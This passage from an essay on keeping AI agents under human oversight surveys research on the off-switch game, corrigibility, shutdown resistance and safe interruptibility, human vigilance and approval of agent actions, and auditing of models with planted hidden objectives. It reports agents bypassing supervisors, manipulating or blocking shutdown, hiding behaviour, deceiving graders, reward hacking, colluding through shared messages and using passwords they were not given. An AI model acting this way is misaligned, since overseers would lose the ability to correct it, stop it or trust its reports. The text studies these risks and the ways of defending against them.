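An engineer who reviews a hundred requests an hour will probably make more mistakes than one who reviews five. In this model, overloading her lets bad actions through and also weakens the agent's reason to ask her. Delay weakens that reason too. If waiting for her to wake up subtracts 3 points, the 60% robot defers only if her error rate is below 10%. Deferring to a supervisor who approves everything without looking is worth 2, the same as acting at once, so any loss from waiting makes bypassing her the better choice.

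A robot is sometimes right to bypass a poor supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. The danger is that a robot may overestimate its own judgement or underestimate its supervisor's. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is too unsure cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss from this excess uncertainty is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

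A fixed error rate simplifies the original model, in which the human errs less often when more is at stake. On one setting, she chooses wrongly about 12% of the time when an action is worth 10 or −10, and about 45% when it is worth 1 or −1. This makes deferring to her more attractive to the robot than the average error rate suggests, provided she can tell important requests from trivial ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot that is certain of an imperfect human's preferences will disable the switch.

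The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as its only source of information. If it could learn what she wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide. More importantly, the result assumes that the robot wants what is good for her. An agent whose only goal is faster tests gains nothing from a veto, however good her judgement. *The Oversight Game* (2025) relaxes this assumption by letting the incentive to ask come from rewards the agent has learned over many steps, but the designers then have to get those rewards right.

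### Agents that accept correction

Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make an agent accept correction. They imagine an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain only about what satisfies people, so its uncertainty doesn't help if the programmers' mistake was to choose satisfaction as the goal.

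"Corrigibility" defines a corrigible agent as one that accepts correction even when its designers have made a mistake. Such an agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' control over any new agents it creates.

*Corrigibility* illustrates this difficulty with an agent that has a shutdown button. The agent receives one reward for doing its work if nobody presses the button, and another for shutting down if somebody does. If the work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 50 instead, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The paper examines a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward for shutdown so that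 the agent expects the same total whether or not somebody presses the button. An agent with this adjustment shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it will not sacrifice any of its work merely to make a press more or less likely.

An indifferent agent also will not sacrifice any work to keep the button effective. If it took one extra second to make the four o'clock script in the Saturday case obey a halt, the agent would not spend it, because the adjustment compensates the agent for whatever it loses at shutdown, including the penalty for leaving the script running.

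The adjustment also rewards an agent for arranging its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 on average if it only watches. It could also build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The compensation for shutdown equals what the agent would expect if the button stayed unpressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the compensation is 10. The agent then expects 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm. In a more harmful case, it might arrange to do damage after any bad news so that people would shut it down.

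Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might stop the betting. They found the neglected button harder to fix and left that problem open. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still described it as open nine years later. That paper also describes a stricter standard from Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. It requires an agent to make sure that a shutdown command arrives whenever carrying on would do more harm than good, so on Saturday night the agent would have to wake the engineer.

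*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent worked out how to escape control, it would turn itself off, so the escape would act as a tripwire. One objection is that the agent might threaten or harm people to make them shut it down. The paper judges this objection not so serious, but it is strongest when the agent cannot shut itself down.

### Agents that learn from interruptions

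Interrupting an agent that is still learning may also teach it to avoid later interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a worker has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives no reward. This lowers the average reward for a trip outside to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody intended the shutdowns to affect which job it chose.

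They call a learning agent safely interruptible if this distortion fades with time, so that the agent eventually behaves as if nobody would interrupt it again. Some standard methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice afterwards, so the estimate doesn't depend on what a worker then forces the robot to do. A similar method called Sarsa uses the choice that actually follows, even if it was forced, so the agent learns to avoid places where interruptions happen. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible. They also prove that an idealised agent, which can learn to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible.

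The proofs assume that the designers have given the agent a correct reward function, which Soares and colleagues thought designers might get wrong. Interruptions must also be uncertain at first and become more reliable over time, because an agent that is always interrupted in the same place might never learn what lies beyond it. The guarantee applies in the long run, so it offers little assurance about how an agent will behave over a single weekend.

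Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly. This is a large gap for today's agents, since developers commonly train language models with such methods. Scheduled interruptions, say at two every morning, are another open problem. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to resist the shutdown, but also no reason to leave its work in a safe state beforehand.

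### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) tries to establish how widespread the difficulty is. His theorems concern agents that can interfere with their own shutdown, so they do not apply to MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that does not know it can be turned off and could not prevent it. He proves that agents able to interfere will tend to do so if they meet certain conditions. A safe agent must therefore break at least one of those conditions. Words such as "prefer" describe how the agent acts and need not imply feelings.

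In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose people will press the button with probability 50%, and the agent can lower this to 10%. If it prefers to keep running, it will interfere. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, that it thinks at least one step ahead, that it favours better odds of getting what it prefers, and that it does not mind tampering with the button in itself. It does not assume that the agent maximises expected utility, as Soares and colleagues had assumed.

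An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but the second theorem suggests that such agents are rare. Suppose an agent can have a short or a long run and discover from zero to five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Each short run can then tie with at most one long run. If a short run with three facts were exactly as good as both a long run with three and a long run with four, the two long runs would be equally good, but the agent prefers four facts to three. So of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run, at most six are ties, and the agent has a preference in the other 30 or more. This argument assumes completeness, the condition that the agent can rank any two outcomes or else treats them as exactly equal.

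According to the third theorem, a more patient agent would give up more to prevent a shutdown. A useful agent should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. If it expects a shutdown tomorrow and sees no value in shutting down, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. Developers could train impatient agents, but those agents would be of little use for a task that takes a weekend.

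Thornley thinks that training the agent to dislike tampering with the button would help but would not give enough assurance. An agent trained not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, mislead the person about to press it or create a copy that ignores it. Even an agent that disliked all such tampering might do it when it saw an unusually large opportunity.

Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about the consequences should become less confident that it ought to carry on. An agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it obeyed, which violates Thornley's condition about tampering. Thorstad agrees that agents will not always do what people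 want, but he thinks this is far from showing that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

This is a good reply to the claim Thorstad targets, that shutdown resistance will lead to human extinction. It is less reassuring about the Saturday case, where the stakes are much lower. An agent told to halt at midnight might reasonably conclude that the engineer had misunderstood the login and that she would welcome faster tests on Monday. The off-switch game shows how such an agent could bypass her while trying to help.

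Thornley proposes giving up completeness. He and his colleagues train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they neither seek nor avoid a longer run. In the simple grid games that Thorstad describes, such agents choose between game lengths at random and collect coins almost as well as possible for whichever length they get. Thorstad objects that if pressing a button extends a game from two moves to five and brings more coins within reach, the agent will still choose the short game about half the time, however many coins the long one offers. Such an agent would have no reason to fight the engineer on Saturday night, but it might also do little to keep a useful run going until Monday.

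## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

In the off-switch game, an agent has less reason to ask its supervisor when she misjudges more often. Stopping a fast agent also depends on the supervisor, who has to notice the problem, understand it and act in time. Since the Second World War, psychologists have measured how well people do this, first with radar operators and later with drivers, security analysts and programmers who use AI agents.

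### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British aircrews spent long flights watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were trained and plainly motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of vigilance research written with tank crews in mind. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

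Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes how Mackworth built a simple imitation of the task. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step every second, and volunteers reported when it skipped a step, which happened only 12 times in 20 minutes. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored it completely. A telephone message urging the volunteers to try harder also improved it sharply, but warning them to expect more skips at a certain time made no difference.

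Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about its cause. A watcher may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or may need to be surer before reporting one. False alarms help to separate the two, because a more reluctant watcher also raises fewer of them. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, describes a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. In most of them, the ability to tell signals from the background fell during the session, with an average effect of 0.73 standard deviations. But Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, attribute the decline in their own task to reluctance. People may also simply stop looking, which is hard to distinguish statistically from a mixture of the other two causes.

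A company could reward the people watching its agents for reporting doubtful cases. This might help those who are reluctant to report, but it won't help those who can no longer tell a problem from normal behavior.

It is also unclear how far the clock test applies to complicated screens. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one experiment in which people watched three displays and got worse from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. The evidence on sleep is more consistent. In a radar simulation, detections fell from 100% to 70% as time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours. The effects of sleep loss are worst in the early morning.

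### Taking back control

If software does the watching, people only need to respond when it raises an alarm. Studies of self-driving cars have measured how quickly people respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. In each study, the car drove itself until an alarm or a hazard required the driver to brake, steer or press a button. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to respond, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

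Individuals also differed, more so in the slower conditions. Drivers who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.3. The table gives the average differences Zhang and colleagues found in studies that compared two conditions directly. The rows on closed eyes, sound and anticipation are each based on five or fewer studies.

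| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Driver holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Alarm with sound, compared with a visual alarm alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Driver able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

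Drivers with more time used some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so part of their delay was deliberate. Some drivers with less time braked or swerved dangerously. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average one, and that the averages exclude drivers who never reacted.

In "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people often handle such moments badly. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave her the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. She has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But she gets little practice, because the machine does the routine work, and she has not been following events closely enough to know what is happening. Operators who ran industrial plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift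 to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

The engineer in the Saturday case is in a worse position than the driver, who can see the road and already knows how to brake. The engineer wakes to an alert with a colleague's name on it, about a run she has not been following, and she may never have stopped a run before.

### Too many alerts

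The alert may also be one of hundreds, most of them false. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a platform for experiments on security analysts, notes that often more than 95% of the alarms from intrusion detection systems are false. Suppose a company gets 400 alerts a day and 20 are real. At five minutes each, checking them all takes more than 33 hours, or more than four eight-hour shifts. Earlier research had found that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common, but *Cry Wolf* notes that few quantitative experiments had tested security analysts.

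*SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes an experiment that injects artificial attacks into a security monitoring centre and compares a set-up that produces many irrelevant alerts with one that produces fewer. The researchers predicted that analysts with fewer irrelevant alerts would be better at identifying an attack but no better at investigating it, because both set-ups would produce the same alerts about the attack itself.

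Teams can also reduce the noise by writing exceptions into their detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that such exceptions accumulate in rule sets and persist. If the company's test machines had set off the odd-login alert every week, somebody might have excluded them, and the agent's Saturday login would then have raised no alert.

### Approving an agent's actions

An agent can instead ask permission before it acts, so that a person has the chance to prevent harm. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally did this by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also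 approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless.

To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the automatic check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

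The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the decline that Mackworth found, though part of it may be because testers who clicked faster reached 50 requests more often. If each dangerous command independently has a 13.6% chance of being rejected, an agent that needs five of them has a roughly even chance of getting all five approved. At a 5% chance of rejection, it would have about the same odds of getting 14 approved in a row.

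Careless approval also gives an agent less reason to ask first. In the off-switch game, the robot that is 60% sure its action is good has an expected value of 2 if it acts at once. Asking a supervisor who allows every good action and 86% of the bad ones raises that to only about 2.6.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. But even if people guarding their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

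Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the agent's work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong, which they can't do when they are away, such as on a Saturday night.

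People also often interrupt agents over quality rather than danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 57% said they watched their agents' output and stepped in when necessary. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

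Wu and colleagues also found that people who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. About a fifth of all respondents often did this when an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files. In the Saturday case, the agent would have asked to read an old log file, which sounds even more harmless. Among developers who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The heaviest users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All these figures rely on respondents' own accounts of their habits.

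### Finding a fault that nothing reveals

A reviewer who does look closely may still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed a test and a comment explained why, and in the other two it passed the test but contained a hidden fault. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 cases (39%), even though they had been told in the instructions that passing the test did not guarantee correct code.

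Participants were usually confident even when they failed to fix the hidden fault, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of those cases. The time they spent was a better guide than their confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes when they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Participants also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judges its reviewers by how much they click or type could therefore reward the less effective ones.

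A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, an engineer who has just dealt with a misbehaving agent may stop looking closely after the next harmless alert.

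Involving people earlier may help. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an agent that split its task into steps, which 16 users could inspect and change as it worked. The users found errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. But the agent then works at the user's pace, so nobody can supervise 1,200 runs this way.

### Seconds to react, hours to diagnose

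People can brake within three seconds, but those who found a hidden fault took almost 11 minutes to deal with one function, even with its requirements in writing. The engineer on Saturday has to establish whether her colleague or an agent used the password and, if it was an agent, which run it was, what else it reached and what it left behind, which can easily take hours.

Diagnosis therefore usually limits how quickly a defender can respond. Suppose the engineer's 45 minutes of reaction time consist of one minute to answer the page, 43 to work out what is happening and one to halt the run. Halving the time she takes to diagnose the problem would save 21.5 minutes, while halving the time she takes to answer the page would save only 30 seconds. Reacting within seconds matters mainly when she already knows what the alarm means and what to do about it.

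She could also halt the run first and investigate afterwards, much as stock exchanges automatically suspend trading when prices fall too far. She would then need only enough evidence to justify a pause. But if 95% of alerts are false, 19 out of 20 pauses will interrupt harmless work. This is tolerable if a paused run can resume where it left off, but not if each pause destroys a weekend's progress. She would still have to find the script the agent scheduled for four in the morning. If she pauses the run at midnight, she has four hours to find it, but if the agent kept running, she might have less than an hour before it did something else harmful.

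Detection is the bottleneck if there is no alarm, or if somebody has to be watching a screen to notice the alarm. The vigilance decrement, which is the decline in people's ability to detect signals the longer they watch, then matters more than reaction or diagnosis.

### Trained teams and clear decisions

These experiments provide little direct evidence about how a trained response team would perform. Most participants worked alone on unfamiliar tasks, with little at stake. A team can share the work, question a colleague's conclusion, take breaks and rehearse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the research on overseeing AI is either theoretical or based on controlled studies with mostly artificial tasks and indirect measures.

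Laboratory experiments can also overstate how well people monitor systems in practice. Mackworth's volunteers saw a signal every 100 seconds on average and knew that more would come, whereas an engineer might go years without seeing an agent break out of its limits. High stakes don't guarantee careful review either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Wartime radar operators also had failures that led to deaths, although they were trained professionals.

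Skilled people may still do well if the system gives them only a few clear decisions. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge's tradition, argues that human variability is an asset and that few of the usual remedies would work without it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference, so the relevant skill seems to be programming rather than familiarity with agents. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their results, which suggests that practice with feedback helps.

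The form of the approval request probably matters too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. A plan shows what the agent intends to do, and there are far fewer plans than actions. People may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, so the higher rate shows that they are paying attention but doesn't show that they are judging correctly.

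Something has to select those few decisions, and people cannot act on any decisions it leaves out. Auto mode asks the user to take over approvals after it has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, which gives her a clear sign that something may be wrong. But the programmer Simon Willison points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. If an agent's harmful action is among that 11%, the user is never asked about it, even though a skilled engineer might have made the right decision.

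## Experiments on profiling, from human offenders to AI models

Somebody has to choose which of an agent's decisions a person will see, and that is easier if the engineer knows how the agent tends to behave. With a good profile, she might be able to predict on Saturday night whether the agent will stop at one borrowed password. Police have used profiles of unknown offenders for decades, and psychologists have tested their accuracy. Since 2025, AI developers have run comparable tests on models.

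### Profiling human offenders

An offender profiler studies a crime scene to infer the culprit's personality, habits, age, job or criminal record. *Quality Of Recent Offender Profiling Research* (Ward, 2024), a student's review of the field, explains that the aim is to narrow the list of suspects rather than name the culprit. Police forces in many countries use the technique, but *Taking Stock of Criminal Profiling* (Snook, Eastwood and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 130 articles about it and found mostly common-sense justifications. Only four studies had compared profilers with other people in a way the reviewers could analyse.

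Snook, Cullen and colleagues describe the usual experiment in *The Criminal Profiling Illusion*. Participants read the details of a solved crime and answer multiple-choice questions about the offender, and the researchers check their answers against the real culprit. There is no agreed definition of a profiler, so Snook and colleagues made two comparisons. One compared a combined group of self-described profilers and experienced investigators with people such as students and psychologists. The table gives the results as correlations, where 0 means no difference between the groups and a positive number means the profilers and investigators did better.

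| What participants predicted | Advantage of profilers and investigators (r) |
|---|---|
| Physical attributes | 0.10 |
| Offence behaviours | 0.00 |
| Cognitive processes | −0.06 |
| Social history and habits | −0.09 |
| Overall score | 0.24 |

Oddly, the advantage is larger for the overall score than for any of the four categories that make it up. This may be because different studies contributed to different rows. Either way, the estimates are very imprecise.

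The other comparison moved the experienced investigators into the non-profiler group. The profilers then scored higher in every category, with an overall correlation of 0.32. If half of all answers are right and the groups are the same size, this corresponds to 66% correct for profilers and 34% for everyone else. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.54, or from 55% against 45% to 77% against 23% on the same assumptions. The profilers' advantage was not statistically significant for offence behaviours, which are closer to what the engineer wants to know than an offender's age or marital status.

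Even if profilers do have an advantage, it might have little to do with reading crime scenes. Serial offenders tend to be of a certain age and have certain convictions, and Snook and colleagues argue that a police officer who knew these general statistics could do as well as the profilers did.

A later review by Bryanna Fox and David Farrington (2018) covered 426 publications on profiling from 1976 to 2016. According to Ward, half of them used no sampling, variables or statistics, though the share using advanced statistics rose from zero to a third after 2005. But better studies of what offenders have in common don't show that a profiler can identify those features in a new case. Ward still found few evaluations of whether profiling works.

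### The case for profilers

Kocsis, Middledorp and Karpin (2008) defended profiling in *Taking Stock of Accuracy in Criminal Profiling*. They argued that the same kind of experiments show that suitably skilled profilers decisively outperform everyone else tested so far. They objected that experienced investigators are not profilers and should not have been grouped with them, and that the 2007 analysis had left out some of Kocsis's data.

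Snook, Eastwood and colleagues replied in *The Importance of Knowledge Cumulation and the Search for Hidden Agendas* (2010). They pointed out that their other comparison had already separated the investigators from the profilers. They could not analyse the missing data because Kocsis had only published them mixed in with older results and declined to share them when asked. Their most damaging point is that the best result for profilers came from 447 participants, of whom only 19 were profilers, and some of those may have taken part in more than one study.

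Kocsis and colleagues are right that the profilers scored higher overall, and this research does not prove that profiling is useless. But 19 people are far too few to support the word "decisively". The quizzes also do not measure whether a profile helps an investigation, which Snook and colleagues regard as unknown.

Police officers are more enthusiastic about profiling. In a 1995 British survey described in *The Criminal Profiling Illusion*, 83% of 184 officers said it was operationally useful. Snook and colleagues think this is partly because of vivid stories, especially that of George Metesky, New York's "Mad Bomber". The psychiatrist James Brussel is famous for predicting that Metesky would be wearing a buttoned double-breasted suit when police caught him. But investigators found Metesky through information about disgruntled employees in personnel files. Similarly, an engineer investigating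 an AI agent would probably do better to start with its transcript than with a profile.

### Judging whether someone is lying

An investigator can also ask the agent what it did over the weekend, but its account may be false, and people are poor at recognising lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined research on 24,483 people who judged whether strangers were lying, in real time and without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly judged 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because people tend to assume that others are honest.

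An accuracy of 54% is even less useful when lies are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 statements about its work and ten are false. A judge with these error rates would catch about five of the lies and mistake 386 true statements for lies, so only about one accusation in 80 would be correct. The error rates come from experiments in which about half the statements were lies. A judge who expected fewer lies would presumably accuse less often, but would then miss more of the lies.

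Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that Bond and DePaulo later analyzed individual judges and found that they differed little in their ability to detect lies. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones, and the best scores, around 75%, were no higher than luck alone would have produced among so many people. A company therefore can't solve the problem by finding a gifted interrogator.

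On the other hand, Bond and DePaulo point out that people's ability to tell lies from truths is real, and about as large as a typical effect in social psychology. The judges in these studies also met a stranger only briefly, whereas an agent's developer can compare its account with a transcript of everything it did. The developer may also have the agent's written reasoning. In OpenAI's 2026 investigation, the models' reasoning was highly explicit about trying to deceive their automated graders. An investigator who has reasoning like that doesn't need to be good at spotting liars, but one who has only the agent's final report is much closer to the position of Bond and DePaulo's judges.

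### The auditing game

An AI model is in some ways an ideal subject for a profiler. Investigators can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail and repeat the test, and inspect the model's internal activity while it answers. But for an ordinary model, they have no known correct answers to check their conclusions against.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then trained it further to conceal that objective. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Four teams of human researchers who did not know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*, a later set of tests built on the same idea.

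This result is better than any in the research on offender profiling, because the teams had to name the objective rather than choose from a list of answers. But four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. The teams also knew they were looking for something, so their job was easier than that of an engineer who doesn't know whether an agent has a hidden objective.

Investigators' access to the model seems to matter a great deal. Sheshadri and colleagues contrast the result with a later game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which investigators looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The investigators could not identify these models with only black-box access, which let them send a model text and read its answers but not look inside it. If the agent in the Saturday case broke into another firm's server, that firm would have even less access, because it would see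 only the traces of the break-in and probably not know which model to question.

### Automated investigators

Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They are also scarce, and an audit takes a lot of their time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company replaced human auditors with AI agents in 2025. One agent, the investigator, played the same game as the earlier human teams. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into concepts people can read.

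A single investigator found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, much as a detective might settle on a suspect too soon. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs had failed independently, at least one out of four would have succeeded about 43% of the time. Many runs together did no better than this, which suggests that they often missed the same thing, or that the agent combining their reports could not tell which report was right.

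Anthropic developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so 42% may be too optimistic. One of Anthropic's other two agents built tests for a behaviour that researchers had already named, which is much easier than discovering one. In 88% of runs, its tests could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. The other agent had a broader job, holding hundreds of conversations with each model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the many suspicious conversations it collected.

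Sheshadri and colleagues tested this kind of investigation on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour they trained four versions of a model, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess, for 56 models in total. An investigator agent then questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens and listed ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

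With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The table shows how a selection of additional tools changed this.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes many varied openings for raw text that the model continues | 58.0% |
| A second AI model prompts the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI model writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
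| Summaries of conversations from a general auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second AI model to generate a wide variety of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own text for the model to continue, it did not use the tool in two thirds of its runs and did no better than with chat alone. More evidence sometimes made the investigator do worse. When it received conversation summaries, it spent much of its time on the suspicions they raised, and it recognised a concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without the summaries. Trying to make models more honest often led them to report faults they did not have, and the investigator followed those false leads.

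Sheshadri and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned from examples of it and were then given the more effective training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a dangerous future model would resemble.

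These success rates are generous because they count an investigator as successful if any one of ten guesses is right, and the engineer on Saturday night can't prepare for ten different motives. Every model in the main test also had a planted behaviour, so the test didn't measure how often the investigator would accuse a model that had none. A behaviour planted by narrow training may also leave clearer traces than one that emerges by accident across the whole of a model's training.

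The tests may also underestimate what automated investigators can do, because they used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools. The set-up will probably still matter, since *Audit tools of the trade*, a paper from October 2026, reports that automated auditors' results can depend on the context they receive.

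The main advantage of automated investigators is speed. They can work through the night and in parallel, which human audit teams cannot. Still, an audit is probably most useful before an agent starts work, because it can take hours to find out that a model tends to use passwords it wasn't given.

### Are dispositions stable?

All profiling assumes that behaviour in one situation reveals something lasting about the actor. Psychologists once explained most behaviour by stable traits. Snook and colleagues argue that many profilers still do, although later research found that situations matter a great deal.

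The FBI's best-known scheme divides offenders into organised and disorganised. An organised offender brings restraints and leaves little evidence, and the scheme predicts that he will do the same next time and that he has a skilled job and a partner. There is little evidence for this kind of consistency. In one study of burglars who robbed businesses, offenders were consistent in where they struck but not in how they got in or what they took. A study of serial killers found no consistency between crimes. Links between crimes and the rest of an offender's life were even rarer. In one exception, rapists who had forced their way into a building were four times as likely as other rapists to have earlier convictions for property crime.

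AI models might be more consistent than people, since their weights ordinarily stay the same during a run. Training can also give a model a lasting tendency. All 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did, even after further training not to admit it. But several of these behaviours appeared only under particular conditions. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An auditor who never claimed to work there could have questioned it at length without discovering this bias.

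The best evidence that the situation matters comes from OpenAI's analysis of the July 2026 case. Its agents were taking a test of 898 tasks, and in each one they had to show that they could exploit a weakness in a piece of software. They were supposed to work separately, but they left one another messages in a shared software store. The test included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in those messages.

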